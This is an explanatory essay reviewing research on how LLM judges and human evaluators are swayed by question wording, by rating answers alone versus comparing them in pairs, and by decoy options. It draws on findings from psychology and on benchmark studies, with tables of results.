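Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, used fixed templates of this sort to test 14 LLM judges. Each judge answered one question about whether a text had a property and another about whether it lacked it:

- whether an answer is truthful, or not truthful (1,000 items)
- whether a response to a harmful request provides concrete, usable guidance, or avoids it (300 items)
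- whether a text is toxic, or non-toxic (1,000 items)
- whether a sentence is grammatically correct, or incorrect (1,000 items)

The judges reasoned step by step and finished with "yes" or "no". A consistent judge says yes to one question and no to the other, so two yeses or two noes are a contradiction. If YY is the share of items with two yeses and NN the share with two noes, the metrics are:

inconsistency = YY + NN

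yes bias = (YY − NN) / 2

Hwang and colleagues define the bias, equivalently, as the overall share of yes answers minus 50%. A judge that answers yes to both questions on 6 of 100 items, and no to both on 2, has an inconsistency of 8% and a yes bias of +2 percentage points. A judge that flips a coin for each answer has, on average, an inconsistency of 50% and no yes bias.

| Judge | Inconsistency | Yes bias (points) |
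|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Larger models were generally more consistent, with exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B version. Llama 3.2 1B had a yes bias near zero because it often answered yes to both wordings of a question and about as often answered no to both, so a low yes bias does not show that a model is a good judge.

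All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models went both ways. The large models' biases are small in absolute terms but large relative to how rarely these models contradict themselves. Roughly four-fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were double noes and roughly four-fifths of Llama 3.3 70B's were double yeses, calculated by combining the two metrics. Four models per developer are too few to show that developers' training methods cause the difference. The direction of the bias also varied by task, with judges leaning towards yes on grammar and toxicity and towards no on truthfulness and harmful guidance.

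Random variation explains little of the disagreement between the two wordings, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran it three times with identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% across the two wordings. They don't report this control for any other judge.

Some contradictions might be defensible on borderline items, since a mildly rude comment may be neither clearly toxic nor clearly non-toxic. In other cases, the written reasons describe the same text in incompatible ways, which counts against this defence. GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, because the response outlined "specific game design elements". It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the response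 gave only a "high-level, generic game description".

Hwang and colleagues point out that they tested negation, not the gain–loss framing studied in research on risky choice. The results are therefore not evidence about loss aversion in LLM judges. The questions about harmful guidance also differ by more than a "not", because "avoid" suggests a deliberate effort that "not provide" does not.

### Disagreeing with "should not"

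Judges may contradict themselves because of the answer format, without changing their opinion. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", then give their reasons.

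If disagreeing with "should not" counts as support for the action, support among four small open-weight models rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not". It rose from 25% to 34% among US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among a group of Chinese models. But human annotators who read a sample of the responses judged that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not genuine. In 25 of those, the reasoning opposed the action. If a response disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong, "disagree" probably expresses disapproval of the robbery. By the annotators' coding, support was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller difference than among the small models.

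"Should" and "should not" are not exact opposites, because someone who considers an action permissible but not required can reject both statements. This hardly affected the results, since the annotators found only one such response among 198.

Elkins and Chun add up the rates of agreement with the two statements and subtract 1, which gives twice the yes bias as Hwang and colleagues define it. On their scale, the small models had a bias of −27 points, the US models −4 and the Chinese models +8. Elkins and Chun interpret the small models' negative value as a failure to take account of "not". A habit of disagreeing with everything would produce the same number, so the measure can't distinguish the two explanations.

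These biases are mostly larger than those of Hwang and colleagues' bigger judges, perhaps partly because the dilemmas have no agreed answers and the models had to commit to a verdict before reasoning. Reasoning models generally did better. Across four wordings, Grok 4.1's support swung by up to 47 points without reasoning and up to 20 with it. Having a judge write "toxic" or "non-toxic" instead of "yes" or "no" would at least make its answer less likely to contradict its assessment.

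### "More", "less" and "equal"

When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether its wording makes a model more likely to make a particular mistake. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of small sums about two people, such as the hours each spends cleaning. Six models had to say in one word whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. The prompts were neutral, asked directly about one relation ("Did Person A spend more…"), or included a hint ("Person A often spends more…"). The hint changes more than the wording, because it also makes a claim about Person A.

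The main measure is how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. When the input began with a neutral prompt, the rate for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for Qwen 2.5 3B. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that a comparative word in the prompt biases errors towards that word. The effect is clearest for "equal", which the models rarely gave wrongly after a neutral prompt but gave wrongly in up to 94% of cases after a prompt that contained the word.

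Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not fit this conclusion for "more". With the question at the end of the input, it wrongly answered "more" in 46% of cases after a neutral prompt, 31% after a direct question with "less" and 20% after a direct question with "more". This may be partly because the reference point switches between question and answer. The direct question is about how the first person compares with the second, while the model must answer how the second compares with the first.

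Reasoning step by step brought most of these error rates below 30%. When the models also had to complete a structured form, they often calculated the totals correctly but repeated the prompt's word in their answer. For example, they reported that Person A spends less when the required answer was that Person B spends more. Shafiei and colleagues collected the answers in May 2025, and current models would solve such sums easily. The results are more relevant to judges that have to give a verdict without working it out first.

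### Asking both ways

The obvious remedy is to ask both the positive and the negative form of the question, reverse the second verdict and average the two. This cancels the effect of a tendency to say yes that is equally strong for both forms. Suppose a judge would call an answer truthful 60% of the time without this tendency, which adds 10 percentage points to the rate of yes answers to either question. The judge then says yes to "truthful?" 70% of the time and to "not truthful?" 50% of the time. Reversing the second figure gives 50%, and averaging that with 70% recovers the original 60%.

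Averaging the results from a question and its negation does harm if the judge ignores the word "not". For example, if the judge answers yes to both questions 70% of the time, reversing the second figure gives 30%, and the average is 50%. Every answer gets this score, however truthful it is, although the first question alone would have distinguished good answers from bad ones.

If a judge gives one verdict under each wording and the two contradict each other, averaging them gives a tie. A developer could have a person decide the 5.7% of items where GPT-5-mini ties, but Qwen 2.5 3B would leave more than half of the items undecided. Averaging also does not correct mistakes that the judge makes under both wordings, such as accepting a popular myth as truthful.

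Averaging the results of a choosing question and a rejecting question gives a compromise between the two. In the updated custody problem, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent when asked who should get it, and 43% did not deny that parent custody when asked who should be denied it, which averages 57%. That average is the right figure only if strengths and weaknesses should count equally. A developer who wants to avoid harmful medical advice may have good reason to give weaknesses more weight.

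An average can also hide that a model is biased in opposite directions. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) studied pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" in tests of social bias, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, a model reads a scenario with too little information to answer a question about two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive if the model's answers follow stereotypes, negative if they go against them and zero if there is no bias.

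On questions about gender, Llama 3.1 8B's answers favoured the stereotype by 2.8 points with positive wording and 6.7 with negative wording, an average of 4.8. When Lim and colleagues had the model revise its own answers, the average fell to 0.3, but the gap between the wordings grew from 3.9 to 5.1. The revised answers went against the stereotype by 2.3 points with positive wording and favoured it by 2.8 with negative wording, so a user who asks only one version of the question still gets a biased answer.

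Lim and colleagues' own method has the model rewrite the question in the opposite wording, draft a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise its answer. This takes four calls per question. In this test it reduced the gap by 92% on average, although a gap of 2.5 points remained for Llama 3.1 8B on gender. They tested the method on questions about social groups, so we don't yet know whether it would make an LLM judge's verdicts on answers more consistent.

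## Judging one answer alone and two side by side

A verdict can depend on whether the evaluator sees one answer or two, even when the question is worded the same way. Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge each item without seeing the other, and joint evaluation when they see the items side by side. In some well-known experiments, the item that gets the higher rating in separate evaluation loses in joint evaluation, which means people did not apply the same standard in both.

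### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries, and two other groups saw one each. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, gives the average prices the students were willing to pay:

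| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The groups that saw only one dictionary priced A $4 higher than B, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.1). People who saw both priced B $8 higher than A, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a shift that large between the two conditions (p < 0.001). Everyone answered with a price, so the kind of response can't explain the reversal.

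Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who see one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover. When they see both, they can compare the entry counts and notice that B has twice as many. According to this evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge alone gain weight in joint evaluation, relative to those that are easy to judge alone.

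The hypothesis also predicts when a reversal should disappear. Hsee tested this with two CD players that each held several discs. One had better sound, with a distortion of 0.003% against 0.01%, but held 5 discs instead of 20. All the students learned that lower distortion is better. Some also learned that most models on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, list the average prices:

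| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| The range on the market as well | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| The range on the market as well | Side by side | $222 | $186 |

Telling students the range in one sentence had the same effect as showing them a second CD player. They then preferred the player with the better sound whether they judged the players separately or side by side.

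In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues tested how such information affects ratings. They asked 294 students to rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score from an unfamiliar test. With no information about the test, students gave an average of 5.1 to an applicant who had scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who had scored 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Language models' ratings of money changed similarly, becoming nearly proportional to the amounts when all the amounts appeared together.

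An evaluator who rates an AI answer without knowing what other answers look like is like the students who had no information about the test. A scored example in the prompt should help, although it improved GPT-5.4's accuracy only slightly in Lail and Markham's test. A strong model may already have learned what a typical answer looks like.

### When the larger set loses

Joint evaluation can also correct a plain mistake. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people who see only one package of baseball cards tend to value ten valuable cards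 more highly than ten such cards plus three cheaper ones.

The same could happen with a vaccine explanation that covers everything another one does and adds a clumsy paragraph on side effects. The clumsy paragraph may lower the rating when evaluators read that explanation alone, but the extra content is obvious when they see both. The analogy fails if the extra paragraph is false, because a reader may not know to ignore it, whereas the owner of the dinnerware can throw away the broken plates.

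When people have to weigh two things they care about, it is less clear whether judging options together or separately gives the better verdict. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment on settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The extra $100 was more noticeable when people compared the settlements, and the inequality when they rated each settlement alone, but neither concern is a mistake.

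### Choosing, pricing and matching

An evaluator gives a number when rating one answer and makes a choice when comparing two, and this difference alone can also reverse the order of two options. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied people who chose between gambles and also put a price on each one. A typical pair might be a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. People often choose the likely win but demand a higher price for the gamble with the large prize. The usual explanation is compatibility, the principle that Shafir later applied to choosing and rejecting. Because a price is an amount of money, the size of the prize has more influence when people name a price than when they choose.

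In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. The more important attribute had more influence on choices than on matching. They used the term contingent weighting for the idea that the weight of each attribute depends on the task.

Take the earlier answers to a worried patient, where A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and B scores 5 and 7. Suppose that an evaluator's overall judgement is a weighted average:

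judgement = w · accuracy + (1 − w) · warmth

If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 when the evaluator chooses between A and B, A gets 6.4 and B gets 5.8. If its weight falls to 0.4 when the evaluator rates each one alone, A gets 5.6 and B gets 6.2. The same person then chooses A but rates B higher, even without random error.

Contingent weighting doesn't explain the CD player result, since telling students the range of distortion does not make sound quality more important to them. If evaluators of AI answers care most about accuracy, contingent weighting predicts that comparisons will favour the more accurate answer. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this only if accuracy is hard to judge alone. Evaluators can easily judge an error they recognise in a single answer, but they may not notice a missing warning until they see another answer that includes it.

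### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured the disagreement between ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI answers. They used Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, to write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately compared them in pairs. Crowdworkers did the same for 500 pairs, with 13 people giving ratings and another 13 making comparisons. To set the ratings against the comparisons, the higher-rated answer in each pair counted as the winner, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

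The two protocols disagreed on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. The full results show what that disagreement consists of:

| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tie under both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Same winner under both | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

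Most of the disagreements involve a tie. The two protocols picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by GPT-3.5. Among pairs where both protocols picked a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The method produced many of these ties. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so two answers often got the same rating. Its comparison prompt didn't offer a tie. Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the model picked a different answer the second time. The 47% of comparisons counted as ties therefore reflect inconsistency, mainly from position bias, rather than judgements that the answers were equal.

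Agreement remains low even when ties are set aside. Ratings and comparisons agreed on 41% of the pairs judged by humans and 42% of those judged by the model. If the two were unrelated but had the same shares of wins and ties, they would still agree on 33% and 38%. GPT-4 did slightly better in a small additional test, with agreement on 50% of pairs.

People also disagree with one another when they use the same protocol. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Human ratings and human comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time under the same scoring. Changing the protocol, which here also meant changing the people, therefore reduced agreement about as much as changing the person alone.

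The protocol may still have had an effect. The 63.1% compares combined labels from three people on each side, while the 62.7% involves a single person's label on one side. Combining labels removes some noise, so if the protocols measured the same thing, agreement across them should have been further above 62.7%.

Some workers explained their verdicts, which helps show how judgements can change when answers are compared. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question and set many rules, including a 30-word limit. The three people who rated the first answer gave it 4, 4 and 5 because it followed some of the rules. The second answer got 2, 1 and 2 from raters who listed the rules it broke. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them liked that it turned the task into a riddle and found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The raters had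 judged each answer against the instruction, while this person judged the answers against each other. Comparison doesn't always have this effect, since the paper's abstract mentions a case in which it favoured accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third protocol, in which the evaluator saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. The winner under these ratings differed from the winner under separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Both protocols used ratings, so the disagreement can't be due to the difference between giving a number and making a choice. We don't know how much of the 58% is noise, because nobody repeated the separate ratings.

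### Each protocol as a test of the trained model

Bansal and colleagues then examined what happens when developers use one protocol to train a model and another to test it. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human evaluators judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate compared with a random Alpaca answer, in percentage points:

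| Protocol in the human test | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

They conclude that each protocol favours the system trained on its own kind of label. The human results clearly support this only for comparisons, since the difference under ratings was 0.7 points on 553 instructions, well within the margin of error. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and a different type of reward model, the system trained on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% when answers were rated, and the one trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% when they were compared. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in that format.

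The same picks gained 11.2 points in one human test and 4.3 in the other, so a test that shares the format of the training labels may overstate the improvement. This is still a risk for developers who use comparisons both to train a model and to test it.

### The same people in both formats

Bansal's experiment can't separate the effect of the protocol from differences between people, because some workers rated the answers and others compared them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people do both. Thirty-three participants from a graduate computer science course labelled 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, with two people labelling each pair. Each person rated the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs.

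| Verdicts compared | Same verdict, including ties | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 12% |

People contradicted themselves across the two formats slightly less often than they contradicted each other within one format. Comparisons were not clearly more reliable than ratings. When comparing, people gave identical verdicts more often but also opposite ones more often, and agreement corrected for chance was nearly the same (a weighted kappa of 0.40 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect).

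Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats measure different things, because agreement was higher within a format than across formats. But this was true only after they had removed the pairs on which people disagreed most within a format, which automatically raises within-format agreement. To show that changing the format matters, they would have needed some people to repeat the same format, to measure ordinary inconsistency.

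The study's best evidence that the two formats differ is that ratings and comparisons produced large disagreements on largely different pairs. The overlap between the two sets of pairs was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two people labelling each pair, though, one careless label is enough to make a pair look difficult. Pooling the labels from both formats barely raised agreement on the size and direction of the preference, from 0.44 to 0.45.

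### A change of style

Seeing two answers together can also lead a judge to give weight to something that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open-weight judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first evaluated pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two side by side, and in 9% when it rated each on its own.

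Style may not account for all of the 35%. The average flip rates in comparisons were 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery. A judge probably wouldn't react equally to such different changes, so part of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. The experiment didn't include a plain paraphrase, which would have shown how large that part is. The prompt for the assertive version also asked for a text that demonstrates deep expertise, so some rewritten answers may really have been better.

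The 9% could be low for an uninteresting reason, which is that ratings may be too coarse to register a small change. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues have relevant data from a second set of questions, where the judge had to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions. Both answers in a pair followed all of them and differed only in style, so a tie was correct. Ratings tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge. Comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed a tie. (It is unclear how fine the ratings were. The paper describes averaging over the probabilities of all seven scores, which would seldom produce exact ties.)

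A high rate of ties is good only if the judge can still recognise a worse answer. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. When the style was left unchanged, the two largest judges could find the better answer under both protocols, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. Making the worse answer sound assertive made comparisons much less accurate if it broke only one or two instructions, but it hardly changed the accuracy of ratings, so coarseness can't be the whole explanation.

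But formatting is ideally suited to ratings, because the prompt states the rules and a judge can check an answer against them without seeing another. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that ratings will do well here and worse on a quality like completeness, which is harder to judge from one answer. Tripathi and colleagues did not test a quality of that kind, so their recommendation of ratings for correctness in general goes further than their evidence.

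Sensitivity to style can affect leaderboard rankings. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons. A ranking based on its ratings changed less.

### Choosing between near-equals

In that experiment, judges rarely declared a tie even when the answers were equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined how stable such choices are. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, evaluated pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers chosen at random, and rated each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

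On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the same judge's most common verdict on that pair. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% in one case. It could exceed 50% because a tie counted as a third outcome. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the reversals in the main experiment reflect position bias, since the order of the answers varied. A judge that always picked the first answer would appear to reverse its verdict about half the time, even though its choices were perfectly predictable.

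Repeating a comparison helps, but each extra repeat adds less. A single comparison had an 87% chance of matching the majority result of 50. Using three raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 repeats weren't enough to reach 95%.

The ratings of the two answers were very close, with an average gap of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparison amplifies differences that are tiny or don't exist. Some of the differences probably do exist, because chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points after 50 ratings per answer, given how much individual ratings varied. On 14 of the 29 tasks, only 2.9% of comparisons went against the majority, and a judge with no preference would not be so consistent. The answers had average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room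 to show that one was better.

A consistent preference may still be a bias, but other evidence suggests that equal ratings often hide a useful preference. Wang and colleagues looked at pairs in which both answers had the same most likely score from a judge, on a scale of 1 to 9. These ties made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. For each tied answer, they averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. The answer with the higher average was the right one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. With a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, to 20%. A developer with access to the probabilities can therefore get finer ratings without showing the judge a second answer.

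### Order from comparisons, level from ratings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares individual ratings with side-by-side judgements by experts, then combines the two methods. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

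The experts agreed with each other more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone produces the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

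The rankings from comparisons were based on far more data. Each expert gave a painting one rating per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons, and a five-point scale can't put 50 paintings in a complete order. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. The result doesn't contradict that of Dsouza and Kovatchev, who looked at verdicts on single pairs, because a ranking built from many comparisons can be reliable even if each comparison is not.

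Scores from comparisons have no natural zero, so they cannot show how good the paintings are. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed as fixed points. (They call these anchors, but they are different from the numbers that pull a rating.) Each painting's score from the comparisons, q, then becomes a rating on the 1–5 scale:

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a·q + b)))

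The fixed points determine a and b. Suppose a painting with q = 0 has an agreed rating of 2 and one with q = 2 has an agreed rating of 4. Then a is about 1.1 and b about −1.1, so a painting with q = 1 gets a 3 and one with q = 3 gets a 4.6. The order of the paintings and the relative distances between them come from the comparisons, and the agreed ratings determine where they fall on the rating scale.

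Two methods of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly the same results with these fixed points. Their ratings differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. This agreement shows that the procedure is stable, but it doesn't show that the experts' level is correct, because both methods used the same fixed points.

### Choosing a protocol

A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough needs a rating, because the better of two answers may still be bad. Ratings also suit criteria that the prompt can state in full, such as a required format or a list of facts. On such tasks, they appear to be less sensitive to style than comparisons are, and clearly describing what the worst and best answers look like should make them more informative.

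Comparisons are more useful when the answers are similarly good or when the trait being judged is hard to assess in a single answer. They also cost more. Rating five answers takes five judgements, while comparing every pair takes ten, or twenty if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues paid GPT-3.5 about 0.6 cents for each rating and 1.3 cents for each pair compared in both orders.

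The better method also depends on how people will use the answers. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only the one they chose. A chatbot's user usually reads a single answer too. A slight difference in liveliness may decide a comparison, yet someone who reads only one of the answers may never notice it. For such qualities, rating each answer alone is closer to the user's experience. But a wrong dose in a medical answer harms the reader whether or not they notice it, so if a second answer helps the evaluator spot the error, comparison is the better test.

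Many projects need both a ranking of answers and a measure of how good each one is. They can follow Zhao and colleagues and collect comparisons for most items, with careful ratings for a few. Alternatively, an evaluator can rate each answer alone and then compare the two, which exposes conflicts between the protocols. The ratings have to come first, since an evaluator can't forget the rival answer after seeing it. Asking for two ratings on one screen takes less work, but the 58% disagreement in Bansal's test shows that it doesn't replace separate ratings. When the protocols produce opposite winners, asking the evaluator which quality decided each verdict is more useful than averaging the results, which would hide the conflict. The comparison may have revealed an omission or merely made one answer seem dull.

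## How the other options and the baseline change a comparison

Under the Bradley–Terry model, showing a third answer should not change the odds of A against B. Choice theorists call this rule independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The usual extension of the model to more than two options makes each option's share of choices proportional to exp(score). Adding an option C therefore reduces the shares of A and B by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

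Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how the rule fails with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet. Suppose that half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats:

| Options shown | dog | cat | feline | Odds of dog against cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50% | | 1 to 1 |
| Three, if IIA holds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 to 1 |
| Three, in practice | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 to 1 |

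Breaking the rule is sensible here, because "feline" only splits the votes of people who like cats. Votes can split in the same way when evaluators choose among several answers from one model, since some of those answers may be near-copies.

Adding a near-copy doesn't break a weaker rule called regularity, which says that adding an option can never increase another option's share. "Dog" stays at 50% and "cat" falls, so neither share rises. Adding some other kinds of options also breaks this weaker rule.

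### Decoys and compromises

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. Of the two answers to a worried patient, A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and B scores 5 and 7. A third answer, D, is a decoy that scores 7 and 3. It is worse than A on both counts but more accurate than B. The attraction effect is that adding D increases the share of people who pick A, even though hardly anyone picks D.

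Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. If an answer C that scores 10 for accuracy and 2 for warmth replaces D, none of the three answers is worse than another on both counts, but A becomes the middle option and gains support relative to B.

One explanation of the attraction effect is that choosing between A and B involves a hard trade-off, and A clearly beats the decoy, D, which gives people a reason to choose A. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models this by treating the decoy as information in favour of the option that beats it.

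Another explanation is that evaluators score each answer by counting how many rivals it beats on each attribute. Without D, A and B each score 1. Adding D raises A's score to 3 (two rivals on accuracy, one on warmth) and B's to 2. When C replaces D, all three answers score 2, so this rule predicts no compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for its own rank-based rule, which can produce the attraction effect but can never make the middle option the most popular.

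A third group of theories uses the range of values. Adding D widens the range of warmth from 3 points to 4 and leaves the range of accuracy at 3. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes two theories that make opposite predictions about the effect. Under relative thinking, a given difference counts for less when the range is wider, so B's lead in warmth matters less and A gains. Under focusing, a wider range draws attention to warmth, which helps B. The attraction effect fits relative thinking.

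Loss aversion can explain the compromise effect. Suppose an evaluator compares each answer with both of its rivals and counts every disadvantage double (λ = 2). A, the middle answer, is 3 points better than B on one attribute and 3 points worse on the other, for a net value of −3. Its net value against C is −2. A wins with a total of −5, compared with −7 for C and −8 for B. If disadvantages and advantages count equally (λ = 1), every total is zero and the middle answer has no advantage. The explanation therefore depends on loss aversion, for which the evidence is disputed.

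According to *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), earlier studies found that the compromise effect is stronger when people have to choose an option and when they lack information. A labelling form that requires evaluators to pick a winner meets the first condition.

### Numbers, words and pictures

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe every option in numbers, as in the example above. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the effect may be limited to options described this way, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. The effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or when they could see even one attribute, such as the quality of a hotel room in a photo. They suggest that people can't make the necessary comparisons with attributes they perceive directly.

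Yang and Lynn (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 types of product, and got a reliable result only 11 times. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that the effect reappears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Both sides can be right, because that design describes the options in numbers. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that the effect is large when people see numbers or graphs of numbers but has very rarely appeared with images of objects or the objects themselves.

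This suggests that classic decoys are a minor problem for evaluators who read free text. A reader can see at once that scores of 7 and 3 are worse than 8 and 4, but must read carefully to tell that one explanation of vaccines is both less accurate and less clear than another. The risk is probably greater when a form or prompt summarises each answer as a row of scores, as a rubric does, because decoys work best under those conditions. Near-copies can split votes in any format, since their effect doesn't depend on numbers.

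### Decoys given to language models

The first decoy experiments on language models also used numbers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked models to choose between products with a price and a quality rating, and then added a decoy that was worse than one of them, the target. Their bias score is the share of choices that went to the target with the decoy present, minus the share without it. The table compares models before and after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses:

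| Model | Target is the expensive product | Target is the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (T5 after tuning) | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 |
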